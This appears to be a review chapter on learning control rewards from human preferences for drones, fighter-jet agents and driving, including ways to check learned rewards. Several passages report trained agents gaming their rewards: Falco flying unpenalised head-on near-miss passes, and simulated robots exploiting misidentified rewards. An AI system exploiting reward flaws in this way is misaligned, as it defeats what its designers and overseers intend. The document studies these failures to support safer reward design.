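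The drone trained in Flightmare, a simulator that keeps the physics separate from the graphics. Song, Naji and colleagues (2020) report in *Flightmare* that a laptop can run 200,000 physics steps per second with 150 drones in parallel, but draw at most 230 images per second. The separation suits preference learning because the controller can train on the physics alone and only the rater needs images.

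The controller receives 19 numbers describing the drone's position, velocity, orientation, rotation and previous command, and sets the total thrust and three body rates (how fast the drone rolls, pitches and yaws). Merk and colleagues trained it for 30 million steps on 50 simulated drones. That is about a week of flying at the 50 commands per second used on the real drone.

### A formula for a good loop

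The researchers also wrote a reward function by hand:

reward = 0.5 × speed around the circle − 3 × distance from the loop's plane − penalties for jittery commands

Speed counts toward the reward only up to a maximum. A drone that circles at 4 metres per second, 10 centimetres to one side of the plane, earns 2 − 0.3, or 1.7, minus any penalty for jitter.

This formula was used to train a drone for comparison, and it served as the synthetic oracle in the trials without a human rater. It has no separate term for the loop's size or roundness, or for the direction the drone points. A lopsided loop could therefore score well if the drone flew it fast and stayed in the plane.

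### Five reward models instead of one

The method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), builds on Preference PPO, a standard method that fits a reward with the Bradley–Terry model and trains the policy with a common reinforcement learning algorithm. At first there are no preference labels, so the drone earns reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. A person then compares pairs of 1.25-second clips. The software picks some pairs at random and others because its reward models make conflicting predictions about them.

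There are five of these reward models, all small neural networks, and each predicts a reward for every moment. REC uses the spread of their predictions to decide how confident to be about a pair of clips:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean_A − mean_B) / √(sd_A² + sd_B²))

mean_A is the return of clip A, averaged over the five networks. To get sd_A, the software adds up the variance of the five predictions at each moment of the clip and takes the square root. The function Φ turns its input into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84.

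Suppose two clips have average returns of 12 and 10. If the standard deviation is 1 for both, REC gives the first clip a 92% chance of being preferred. If it is 4 for both, the chance is only 64%. The standard deviation has the same effect as beta in the Bradley–Terry model, except that it varies from pair to pair instead of being fixed.

The spread measures how much the networks still have to learn about a clip, not how often the rater makes mistakes. If all five networks gave identical predictions, the formula would treat a misclick as impossible. To prevent this, the researchers penalise the networks when their average spread differs from 0.05 per moment. A 1.25-second clip has about 62 moments at 50 per second, so at that spread, a difference of 0.56 between two returns gives an 84% probability that the rater picks the clip with the higher return.

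The formula also treats the networks' errors at different moments as independent. They probably are not, because successive moments of flight look alike, so a network that overrates one will probably overrate the next. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation for a clip of this length would be about eight times the formula's value.

REC makes two more changes. During training, the drone's reward is the average of the five networks' predictions plus a random bonus, which is never negative and averages about 0.8 times the spread. This rewards the drone for trying manoeuvres that the networks can't yet score reliably, which produces useful clips for the rater. Before each refit, the software also tests every network on the newest labels and restarts the worst one with random weights. This stops a bad network from distorting the spread and keeps the five from becoming too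 similar.

### Results with a synthetic oracle

Merk and colleagues first used 1,000 labels from the oracle. They added the parts of REC one at a time, on the powerloop and on a simulated walking robot. The table shows the best score during training under each task's hand-written reward, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation.

| Training method | Powerloop | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
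| Hand-written reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 930.7 ± 12.0 |
| Standard preference method | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 719.0 ± 9.3 |
| With the new probability formula | 281.0 ± 187.4 | 777.5 ± 66.2 |
| With the formula and the bonus | 153.9 ± 174.2 | 829.4 ± 55.5 |
| REC (formula, bonus and resetting) | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 815.1 ± 43.3 |

On the powerloop, REC reached 88.4% of the score from the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for the standard method. But their scores differ by 143.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the standard method's runs, and each method had only three runs. REC may well be better, but the difference could also be due to chance.

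The spreads are wide because the powerloop is hard to discover. The drones often got no further than a first half-flip, so a run tends to go either well or badly. Even training on the hand-written reward was unreliable, which makes it a poor baseline for the 88.4%.

The researchers' conclusion that the probability formula and the bonus bring the largest individual gains holds for the walking robot but not for the drone. Adding the bonus without resetting lowered the drone's score from 281.0 to 153.9, and adding resetting then raised it to 382.4. Perhaps one bad network increased the disagreement among the networks, and the drone collected bonuses for useless flying. The scores also vary so much that the drop could be chance. Nobody tested resetting on its own, so REC might do just as well on the powerloop without the bonus.

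### One rater and 1,000 labels

In the human trial, one person compared 1,064 pairs of simulator clips and answered "I can't tell" for 64, which the software discarded and replaced. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Watching every clip once would take about 44 minutes, so most of the time went on deciding, replaying or waiting.

Based on the published settings, the rater appears to have compared clips in ten rounds, 400,000 steps apart. If so, the last round came about 4 million steps into a 30-million-step run, and the rater never compared clips from later in training. This would be a milder version of the problem that Christiano and colleagues found in Pong.

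Because there was no true score to go by, the rater chose which saved version of the policy to keep, and so did see the later behaviour. But this check isn't independent, because the same person designed the hand-written formula, gave the labels and picked the final policy.

Merk and colleagues then compared the rater's 1,000 answers with the formula's scores for the same pairs:

| | Rater chose clip 1 | Rater chose clip 2 | Rater called a tie |
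|---|---|---|---|
| Formula scored clip 1 higher | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula scored clip 2 higher | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding the 76 ties leaves 924 pairs. The rater and the formula agreed on 561 of these (323 + 238), or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

### A poor formula or a noisy rater?

The researchers attribute the disagreement to the formula. They think people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to score moment by moment. They argue that inexperience can't explain the disagreement, because the rater had designed the formula and knew exactly what the task was.

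This argument has some merit, because the formula has no term for roundness, which anyone watching a loop would notice. People are also good at comparing movements on a single visible quality. In *AlignDiff* (2023), raters' judgments of a simulated walking robot matched its measured speed 97% of the time and its torso height 98% of the time, excluding ties, so it would be surprising if a careful rater misjudged 39% of drone clips.

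But part of the researchers' explanation also counts against their own method, because REC's networks score one moment at a time and add up the results. If good timing can't be written as a score for each moment, REC can't learn it either. It can learn some kinds of smoothness, because its inputs include the previous command. The clips also lasted only 1.25 seconds. At the minimum speed for a 1.5-metre loop, a drone covers just over half a circuit in that time, so the rater may seldom have seen a whole loop in one clip.

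Some of the disagreement must be the rater's own mistakes. Suppose the rater's real preferences match the formula on a share q of the pairs, and the rater answers wrongly at random on a share e. Then:

agreement = q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that human raters made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons. If e is 10%, an agreement of 60.7% gives a q of 63%. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites research in which human labellers disagreed with one another about 25% of the time. That figure includes differences of taste, but even if e were 25%, q would only rise to 71%. Random mistakes of this size explain some, but not most, of the gap.

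The 60.7% agreement also depends on which pairs the rater saw. The software chose pairs on which its networks made conflicting predictions, and in many of these the two clips were probably close in quality. The formula never produces a tie, even when two clips score almost the same, and on such pairs a perfect rater would agree with it only about half the time. If 79% of the pairs were this close and the rater agreed with the formula on all the others, agreement would also be 60.7%. That share seems too high, since the rater called only 76 ties, but a smaller one could still lower agreement noticeably.

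In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to compare each pair of clips of a simulated robot and took the most popular answer. In the first round of labels, that answer matched the hand-written reward on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. These figures seem to count human ties as mismatches. Counted the same way, the drone figure would be 56%. One person's mistakes hardly affect a vote among 50, so a hand-written reward can evidently disagree with people for reasons other than individual mistakes.

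The same study also gives a reason to distrust a single rater. Agreement among its 50 raters, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was only about 0.1 in the first round. It rose to 0.45 by the last round, when the robot's movements had more structure. A second person labelling the drone's early tumbles might have given quite different answers.

The formula probably leaves out things that this rater cared about. But the 60.7% agreement doesn't measure how often the formula is wrong, because it also depends on the rater's mistakes and the choice of pairs. Merk and colleagues leave a study with several independent raters for future work. Two simpler checks would also help. Showing the same rater some of the pairs again a week later would measure the rater's consistency. The 924 pairs could also be sorted by the difference between the formula's two scores. If agreement is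 close to 100% where the difference is large, the disagreements are mostly close calls, but if it stays near 60%, the formula is rewarding the wrong things.

The drone learned the powerloop despite the low agreement. Metcalf and colleagues saw something similar with the running robot, where people's labels matched the hand-written reward least often. After the first round, robots trained on people's labels scored at least as well as those trained on an oracle's. Early in training, almost any sensible label improves the policy.

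### What a video doesn't show

A person watching a drone can see the shape of its path and roughly how smooth it is, but can't directly perceive body rates, thrust commands or energy use, according to the discussion in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*. A controller might hold a neat circle by making rapid small corrections that waste energy and strain the motors. The hand-written formula penalises rapid changes in the commands, but a rater would only notice them if they made the drone visibly shake.

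This could account for some of the 363 disagreements. Suppose the first clip shows a slightly rounder loop and the second has much smoother commands. The rater picks the first, while the formula scores the second higher. Neither is wrong, because they judge different things. An engineer who cares about the motors would want to keep the jitter penalty and learn the rest of the reward from the rater.

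The camera angle also affects which errors a rater can see. A side view shows the loop's full shape, but sideways drift only moves the drone towards or away from the camera, which is hard to judge. An edge-on view makes the drift obvious but hides the loop's roundness. Sideways drift is the error the formula penalises most, at 3 points per metre, and a rater with a side view could easily miss it. The researchers acknowledge that the viewpoint can bias the labels, and suggest showing several views or adding control measurements to the screen. However, a rater who can see a measurement may simply choose the clip with the better number.

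Judging by eye also gets harder as the flying improves. In the study by Metcalf and colleagues, robots trained on people's labels kept up with those trained on the oracle's until the last round, then fell behind. From then on, people's standing robot averaged 61% of the score achieved with the true reward, compared with 96% for the oracle's. The researchers think people struggle to guide a robot once its behaviour is close to the goal. The oracle had an advantage because the test used its own reward function, but the robot that people had taught to "walk" was running, with both feet off the ground at once.

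Judging by eye is more reasonable for acrobatics than for a car or a jet, because a drone has no passengers and much of the point of a powerloop is how it looks to spectators. An experienced drone pilot might also care about how much thrust is left to correct a mistake near the ground, and might see signs of trouble that other people miss. The researchers don't say whether their rater could fly a powerloop.

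### From the simulator to a real drone

The policies ran on the real drone without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. This only works if the simulated drone responds much like the real one, so Merk and colleagues modeled the rotors and the air in detail and corrected the model with measured data. The drone's motors can produce 6.5 times its weight in thrust, which leaves plenty of power for a loop.

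The researchers flew four policies: one trained on the hand-written reward, one on the oracle's labels with the standard method, one on the oracle's labels with REC, and one on the human labels with REC. All four flew continuous powerloops. This is good evidence that a reward learned from a person's choices can produce a policy that works on real hardware. The flights don't show that REC produces better flight than the standard method, since both succeeded. They also don't show how often training fails, because the researchers chose the two policies trained on the oracle's labels for having the best simulated scores.

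The only evidence from the real flights is long-exposure photographs and a video, with no count of attempts or crashes. Nobody compared the four real drones in a blind test, which would have been an easy way to find out whether spectators prefer the loop learned from human choices to the one learned from the formula.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, point out that even a fixed policy trained with an accurate simulator can encounter conditions that were absent from its training, such as disturbed air or worn hardware. Engineers then have to leave larger safety margins, which makes the flying less agile. A preference-trained drone has the same problem, and its rater approved only simulated flights, so on a windy day the real drone might fly a loop that the rater would have rejected.

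The researchers also trained the drone to fly a vertical figure-8, made of two powerloops, using only human choices and the same settings, and the real drone flew it too. This demonstrates the method better than the powerloop does, because a person's choices replaced the formula altogether. The researchers say it illustrates how non-experts could teach a drone new manoeuvres. They haven't tested that, and the rater in the powerloop trial knew the task well enough to have written its reward function.

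## Fighter-jet agents trained on hand-written rewards and judged by pilots

In the drone study, a person's choices during training shaped how the drone flew. The best-known fighter-jet controllers instead learned from rewards that engineers wrote by hand, and most pilots gave their opinions only after training, too late to change how those controllers flew.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to see whether software could learn the basic manoeuvres of a dogfight, a close-range fight between two aircraft. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots. Eight teams had less than a year to train their controllers.

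The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Each controller receives the exact position, speed and attitude of both simulated F-16s. It can adjust the stick, rudder and throttle up to 50 times a second, whereas the controller in the Bristol jet simulator acted about once a second. An aircraft scores by keeping its nose on its opponent within a set range, and loses outright if it drops below 1,000 feet.

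At the first trial, in November 2019, the controllers struggled to fly at all. The programme's manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, recalls in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that by January, pilots thought some of the flying looked like their own basic manoeuvres. In the final that August, the winning controller, Falco, beat an F-16 instructor pilot 5–0. The pilot, whose call sign was Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that the runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, also beat a graduate of the F-16 instructor course 5–0.

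These scores show who won but don't measure how well either side flew. Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls, so he felt none of the g-forces. The software also had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides.

### What the engineers rewarded

Heron Systems, the small company that developed Falco, has described the agent's reward only in words. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, says the reward was simple and depended mainly on the distance to the other aircraft and the angle between Falco's nose and that aircraft. Falco trained for the equivalent of 31 years of flying against a large group of other controllers.

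Heron put expert handling first because a controller must fly precisely to use the opportunities it finds. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, and its developers emphasised smoothness, which they credit for its steady aim.

Pope and colleagues published Lockheed Martin's reward in full. Their controller has three policies, each with its own reward function, and a fourth policy that chooses between them ten times a second. All four include this penalty for flying low, with altitude in feet:

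altitude penalty = −4 × [1 − σ((altitude − 1,300) / 20)]

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as before. The penalty is almost zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and 3.97 at 1,200. It is therefore close to its maximum 200 feet above the altitude at which the aircraft loses. The formula for the Chase task in the Bristol simulator had no such margin, and the jet in that task flew just above the altitude limit.

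The penalty is added to the other rewards, which can still outweigh it. The policy that chooses between the other three can earn up to 5 points for accurate pointing, so at 1,200 feet it could still have a net gain of about 1 point. In practice this did little harm. The version Lockheed Martin entered in the final never lost by flying too low in 300 test fights.

The rewards did much less to keep the two aircraft apart. Only one of the three policies had a penalty for getting too close, and it applied only when the agent was chasing its opponent from behind. The printed formula penalises distances above 800 feet instead of below, but this is probably a misprint, since Pope and colleagues describe the term as a penalty for closeness. The other two policies, trained without this penalty, learned to fly at the opponent head-on.

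The team designed one of these rewards with advice from fighter pilots, and a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched a few replays while the engineers adjusted the reward formulas. This process resembles the informal trial and error that Knox and colleagues found in driving research.

### The safety rule that cost nothing to break

In training, US fighter pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or attack from nearly head-on. Falco did both, flying straight at its opponent and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020).

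Nobody had programmed the controllers to fly head-on. Darcey thinks that they became so good at conventional manoeuvres in training that many of their fights ended in draws. Those that flew head-on won more often, and Heron selected the winners. DeMay and colleagues warn that rewards built from expert knowledge often encourage unintended behaviour, but here the problem was that the simulator had no 500-foot limit, so a near miss was not penalised.

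Earlier versions of Falco had dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, and lost the fight each time. Heron made fixing this its priority before the final. In the fifth fight, Banger flew down towards the limit, perhaps hoping that Falco would break it, but Falco stayed above it. Training had removed this losing habit, though Falco kept another dangerous habit that won fights.

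Even the simulator's altitude limit was lenient. A US Navy squadron commander, writing for The War Zone, puts the usual minimum in this kind of training at 5,000 feet above the ground, five times the simulator's limit.

### What the pilots thought

Banger told Aviation Week that training rules build habits, and that a human pilot may be uncomfortable flying where a collision is possible. Falco could exploit that discomfort. But Banger also said it would show "a lack of integrity" to deny trusting the software's fine control. The Navy commander also praised how efficiently Falco used energy and how well it sustained hard turns.

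The pilots admired the precision, but at least one of them would have been uneasy about the margins. Separate safety labels, like those Gong and colleagues collected for driving, could record both opinions, which a single preference label could not.

Approval also depended on the circumstances. Banger would welcome the same head-on manoeuvre from an autonomous aircraft on the same side in real combat. Javorsek says both simulated aircraft, including Banger's, routinely broke the training limits. A pilot's behaviour in a simulator is therefore not a reliable guide to what they would accept in a real aircraft.

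A different problem, according to Darcey, is that other pilots have to be able to predict what the software will do. "A human's not going to do that," he says of the head-on passes. If Falco flew alongside a human partner and relied on the partner to fly the same way, it would respond badly when the partner did something else. The simulated fights didn't test this, because each involved only two opposing aircraft.

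These comments came after a public event and were mostly about a single controller. Nobody ran a blind test in which a group of pilots rated the flights without knowing which aircraft had a human pilot. The replays existed, so the test would have been easy to run.

### Learned controllers in a real F-16

The next stage put people on board the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Defense Daily's *AFMC Heralds Advanced Fighter Maneuver Testing of X-62A VISTA Drone* describes 12 test flights in December 2022 in which learned controllers flew it through advanced manoeuvres. Mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot followed in 2023, and DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) reports that they were the first of their kind in the air.

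In May 2024, US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft while software flew it. Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that it reached more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a nearby crewed jet. The flight was a public show of trust after weeks of tests.

Pilots stay on board during the X-62A's tests and are responsible for safety. They can switch the learned controller off, but they did not need to during the 2023 dogfights. Deciding whether to switch it off is a more serious judgement than commenting on a replay, because the pilots are in the aircraft, but it is also very coarse. If the controller passes another jet 2,000 feet away on one flight and 510 feet away on the next, the pilot may leave it on both times but would hardly think the two passes equally good.

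The X-62A can also enforce limits from outside the learned controller. In two test campaigns in April 2026, it followed the software's commands and stayed within the operating limits its users had set, according to ExecutiveGov. One campaign focused on improved safety protocols.

Unlike a penalty in the reward, a limit of this kind blocks the command, so no bonus can outweigh it. Lockheed Martin's simulated jet, by contrast, could make up for flying low by pointing accurately. But the limit doesn't protect against dangers that the engineers left off the list. A controller that never encountered the limit in training may also repeatedly fly right up to it, which would be safe but unpleasant for the crew.

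The programme was still growing in late 2026. The Air Force is upgrading the X-62A's radar and other sensors, as The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) describes. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts (flights towards a live airborne target) over eight missions. The controller located the target with a real sensor, so unlike Falco it did not have perfect information.

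In July, DARPA (2026) announced that a learned controller was flying, under human supervision, one of a group of ordinary F-16s converted for such tests. By October, the Air Force had received more than 30 proposals for X-62A experiments in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, although it had planned for only three, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

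An intercept count measures how often the aircraft reached its target, but not whether the crew thought the turns were smooth or whether they had their hands near the switch.

### Two jet papers from 2026

*A preference-based Reinforcement Learning method of maneuver decision-making in air combat* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gets its preferences from a formula rather than from pilots. The method addresses a common problem with hand-written rewards, which is that the small rewards a controller earns at every moment (dense rewards) can favour different flying from the rare rewards for an outcome such as winning or crashing (sparse rewards).

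Suppose flight A earns 30 points for position and loses 2 for flying low, then crashes. Flight B earns 20 for position, loses none and survives. With equal weights, A's dense total is 28 and B's is 20, although B had the better outcome. The software compares the sparse totals, records B as preferable and adjusts the weights on the dense rewards. If it halves the weight on position and quadruples the weight on altitude, A scores 7 and B scores 10.

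Zhang and colleagues report a win rate above 50% and very few crashes. Their method uses the comparison of outcomes as a synthetic oracle, so it can make a hand-written reward more consistent but can't add anything about handling that the designers left out.

In the other paper, Cilan and colleagues trained a controller to match a test pilot's recordings of aerobatic manoeuvres. They want to use it to teach pilots to fly the Hurjet trainer. Because expert recordings are expensive, they had only one for each manoeuvre, which makes it hard to distinguish what the pilot intended from a momentary wobble. Their hand-set reward weights favoured the flight-path angle for a loop and roll for a barrel roll, but they found that different weights could produce equally capable controllers with careful tuning of the training settings.

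A demonstration for trainees would need to be reliable in varied conditions. The controllers handled different starting directions and flying one manoeuvre straight after another, but barrel rolls became distorted when they started at an altitude not covered in training. The test pilots who helped evaluate the controllers worked for Turkish Aerospace.

The same team gave experts more influence in *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan and colleagues, 2026). The system takes over at the push of a button when a pilot has lost control of the aircraft's attitude. Control engineers and other experts commented on its behaviour, and the team turned their comments into hand-written reward terms, such as a penalty for negative g, which lifts the crew out of their seats. The experts then judged the result better than conventional control. This is encouraging,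 but the experts were judging a system built to meet their own requests.

### Rating an aircraft from 1 to 10

Test pilots have had a standard way to report such judgements since 1969, when George Cooper, a NASA test pilot, and Robert Harper, an engineer at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published the Cooper–Harper scale. The pilot first flies a task with two agreed standards. In formation flying, for example, staying within 5 feet of the right position might count as "desired" performance and within 10 feet as "adequate". The pilot then works through up to three questions:

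| Question | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft controllable? | 10 | Next question |
| Is adequate performance possible with a tolerable workload? | 7, 8 or 9 | Next question |
| Is it satisfactory without improvement? | 4, 5 or 6 | 1, 2 or 3 |

Lower numbers are better. Within each group, the number depends mostly on how hard the pilot had to work to make up for the aircraft's faults. A rating applies only to the task flown, so an aircraft might get a 2 for cruising and a 7 for landing in a crosswind.

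Suppose a pilot flies the formation task with four versions of an aircraft's control software and rates each one. With version A, the pilot holds position within 5 feet with little effort and rates it a 3. Version B gets a 5 because the pilot can stay within 10 feet, but only with considerable effort. Version C gets a 7 because the pilot can't stay within 10 feet, and version D gets a 9 because it takes intense effort just to keep control.

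In paired comparisons, the pilot would prefer A to B and C to D. The two labels look the same, even though A is ready to use and C has major faults. More comparisons could rank all four versions, but they would not show that B's handling is tolerable and C's isn't.

Comparisons have an advantage over ratings when two versions are close, because a pilot may give both a 3 and still clearly prefer one. Ratings are also hard to use directly as rewards, because the step from 6 to 7 means that the aircraft has failed the task, while the step from 2 to 3 is a mild annoyance. An aircraft that is pleasant on one task, with a rating of 2, and uncontrollable on another, with a rating of 10, averages a 6, which doesn't describe how it handles on either task.

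The Cooper–Harper scale suits learned software that helps a human pilot fly. In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 in which a neural network adjusted the controls after a simulated failure, and test pilots assessed the aircraft's handling in formation flight. The scale is less suitable for a controller like Falco, which flies without a pilot, because the ratings depend on the pilot's workload. DeMay, Pope, Cilan and their colleagues report no Cooper–Harper ratings for their controllers.

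A safety pilot on the X-62A could answer a modified version of the questions. The second might be whether the controller can do the task without the pilot having to watch for the moment to take over, and the third whether the pilot would change anything about how it flies. The test team would have to check that different pilots give similar answers, because a pilot who trusts the software too readily would rate it too highly.

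## How a learned reward can be checked before it controls a vehicle

Engineers can find some faults in a controller's reward function on paper or in a simulator before the controller flies, whereas a safety pilot can judge the controller only in flight. Engineers can also limit what the controller is allowed to do, in case they miss other faults.

### The crash rate at which driving still pays

Knox and colleagues, whose review found that seven of nine driving rewards scored a crash above staying parked, also calculated how much risk the other two allowed. They compared three outcomes: arriving safely, crashing halfway and staying parked. If the return for parking lies between the other two, there is a success rate p at which driving and parking earn the same on average:

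return for parking = p × return for arriving + (1 − p) × return for crashing

One of the two rewards was for a car driving about 20 metres across a junction. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 if it crashes and gains 1 if it gets across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a safe crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car stays still until the 20-second time limit.

| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
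|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | −100 × 0.01 | −1.0 |

Solving the equation gives p = 0.835. A car could crash on 16% of its attempts and still receive a higher reward than a parked car. That is about five safe crossings per crash, or one crash every 110 metres.

The other reward was the strictest of the nine, with a break-even point of about one crash per kilometre. The researchers' rough estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 and 17 works out at one crash per 2,000 kilometres. To have its break-even point at even that rate, the junction reward would need a crash penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10. This comparison is a little unfair, because crossing a junction is more dangerous than driving an average 20 metres, but that can hardly explain a factor of 18,000.

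One objection is that a car that still drives badly would respond to such a large penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or with a small penalty that rises to its full value as the driving improves.

When a reward is learned from comparisons between clips of equal length, the labels don't determine what constant should be added to the reward at every step. Adding 0.02 per step to the junction reward would move the break-even point from one crash per 110 metres to one per 1.1 kilometres. Adding 0.06 would make staying parked better than crossing safely. An arbitrary constant can therefore decide whether a learned reward passes this test, so engineers have to set it deliberately.

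A related check is more useful for handling. An engineer takes a recorded drive with a fault, changes as little as possible to remove the fault, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the faulty drive scores higher, training will encourage the fault. If both score the same, the reward probably lacks a term for the fault. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The car is never in danger, but the passenger briefly worries that the driver hasn't seen the hazard.

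Both checks cover only the outcomes that someone thought to compare, and someone still has to decide what crash rate is acceptable. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term of the reward in money, since governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, but it would be harder to agree on a price for frightening a passenger.

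### Do raters compare totals or mistakes?

Most of the methods in the earlier sections assume that a rater compares the total reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash ends up with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher total, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

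The researchers propose that people compare regret instead, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving from the same starting point. If the same action always has the same result, then:

regret = best return from the start − (rewards in the clip + best return from the end)

Suppose a scrape costs 5 points and a crash costs 100:

| Clip | Best return from the start | Rewards in the clip | Best return from the end | Regret |
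|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The second driver did as well as anyone could have done from that position, so the regret is zero.

The researchers taught online participants a delivery game to find out which model describes people better. A van on a 10-by-10 grid earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and pays a dollar or two for most moves. The participants learned these values, so the researchers knew the true reward function. They removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

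The average log-loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. This means the typical probability given to people's actual answers was about 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model is better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

With about 180 labels or more, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had selected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model, and without those pairs, its van drove worse than one moving at random.

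If raters judge by regret but the software assumes they compare total reward, it will misinterpret some of their choices. In the brick-wall example, it can only fit the rater's choice by giving a scrape a higher reward than a fast approach with no contact. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake more generally. The fitted numbers measure how far each action falls short of the best one available, rather than how good an outcome is. That shortfall depends on the vehicle. Braking 30 metres before a junction may be ideal in a small car but far too late in a loaded lorry, so engineers couldn't safely reuse the numbers from one vehicle in the other.

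Even raters who do compare total rewards, and do so without error, may not reveal how much risk they would accept. Knox and colleagues show this with a gamble, which can be restated as a car pulling out at a junction. Waiting earns 0, while pulling out has an even chance of gaining 11 points or losing 10, so pulling out is better on average. If the gain were 9, waiting would be better. In both cases, the rater ranks the successful attempt first, waiting second and the failed attempt last, so the labels are identical even though the best policy differs.

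The regret model also depends on a demanding assumption, that raters can recognise the best possible action. A test pilot might be able to do this for a landing, but a passenger probably couldn't. The delivery game doesn't involve smoothness or timing, so its results are only indirect evidence about how people judge handling.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a study of how to get raters to choose in the way the software assumes, says total reward remains popular because it is simpler and much research builds on it. A team that plans to use total reward could first show its experts pairs of clips with similar totals, where the vehicle ends up in danger in only one clip. If the experts nearly always reject that clip, the team should change the preference model or use longer clips.

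### Predicting the labels for the wrong reasons

The reward tree for the Chase task used closing speed, which only happened to correlate with good flying. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how much damage such features can do. They used three simulated robot tasks, none involving driving or flying. For each task, they took an expert policy, added varying amounts of random action to get good and bad recordings, and had a synthetic oracle label 52,326 pairs. They fitted a neural-network reward, tested it on pairs from other recordings and then trained a policy on it.

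| Task | Test labels predicted correctly | Success rate with the true reward | Success rate with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the patient's face in nearly all the recordings. The network learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, so the robot sometimes carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in good recordings, and the trained arm folded up and spun at speeds that were rare in the recordings.

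The test labels did not reveal these faults because the test recordings came from the same source as the training recordings. Training pushes a policy toward whatever behaviour scores highest, which can be well outside the recorded behaviour.

A better warning sign was each policy's score under the learned reward it was trained on. In the reaching task, the spinning arm had a return of 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. The failing policy also scored higher in the other two tasks. Engineers could run a version of this check without knowing the true reward by using the learned reward to score both the trained controller and recordings of a skilled driver or pilot. If the controller scores far higher, it either outperforms the expert or exploits a flaw in the reward. Other experts could then watch both to judge which explanation is right.

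Removing irrelevant inputs helped a great deal in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the network had misused a relevant input. When relevant inputs about the food were hidden from the network, the success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without those inputs. A pilot's labels could cause the same problem if they depend on something missing from the feature list.

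Tien and colleagues collected all their labels before training. Collecting more labels during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, can correct some of these errors, so the table probably overstates the danger for methods that do this. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the recorded behaviour, but this worsened performance.

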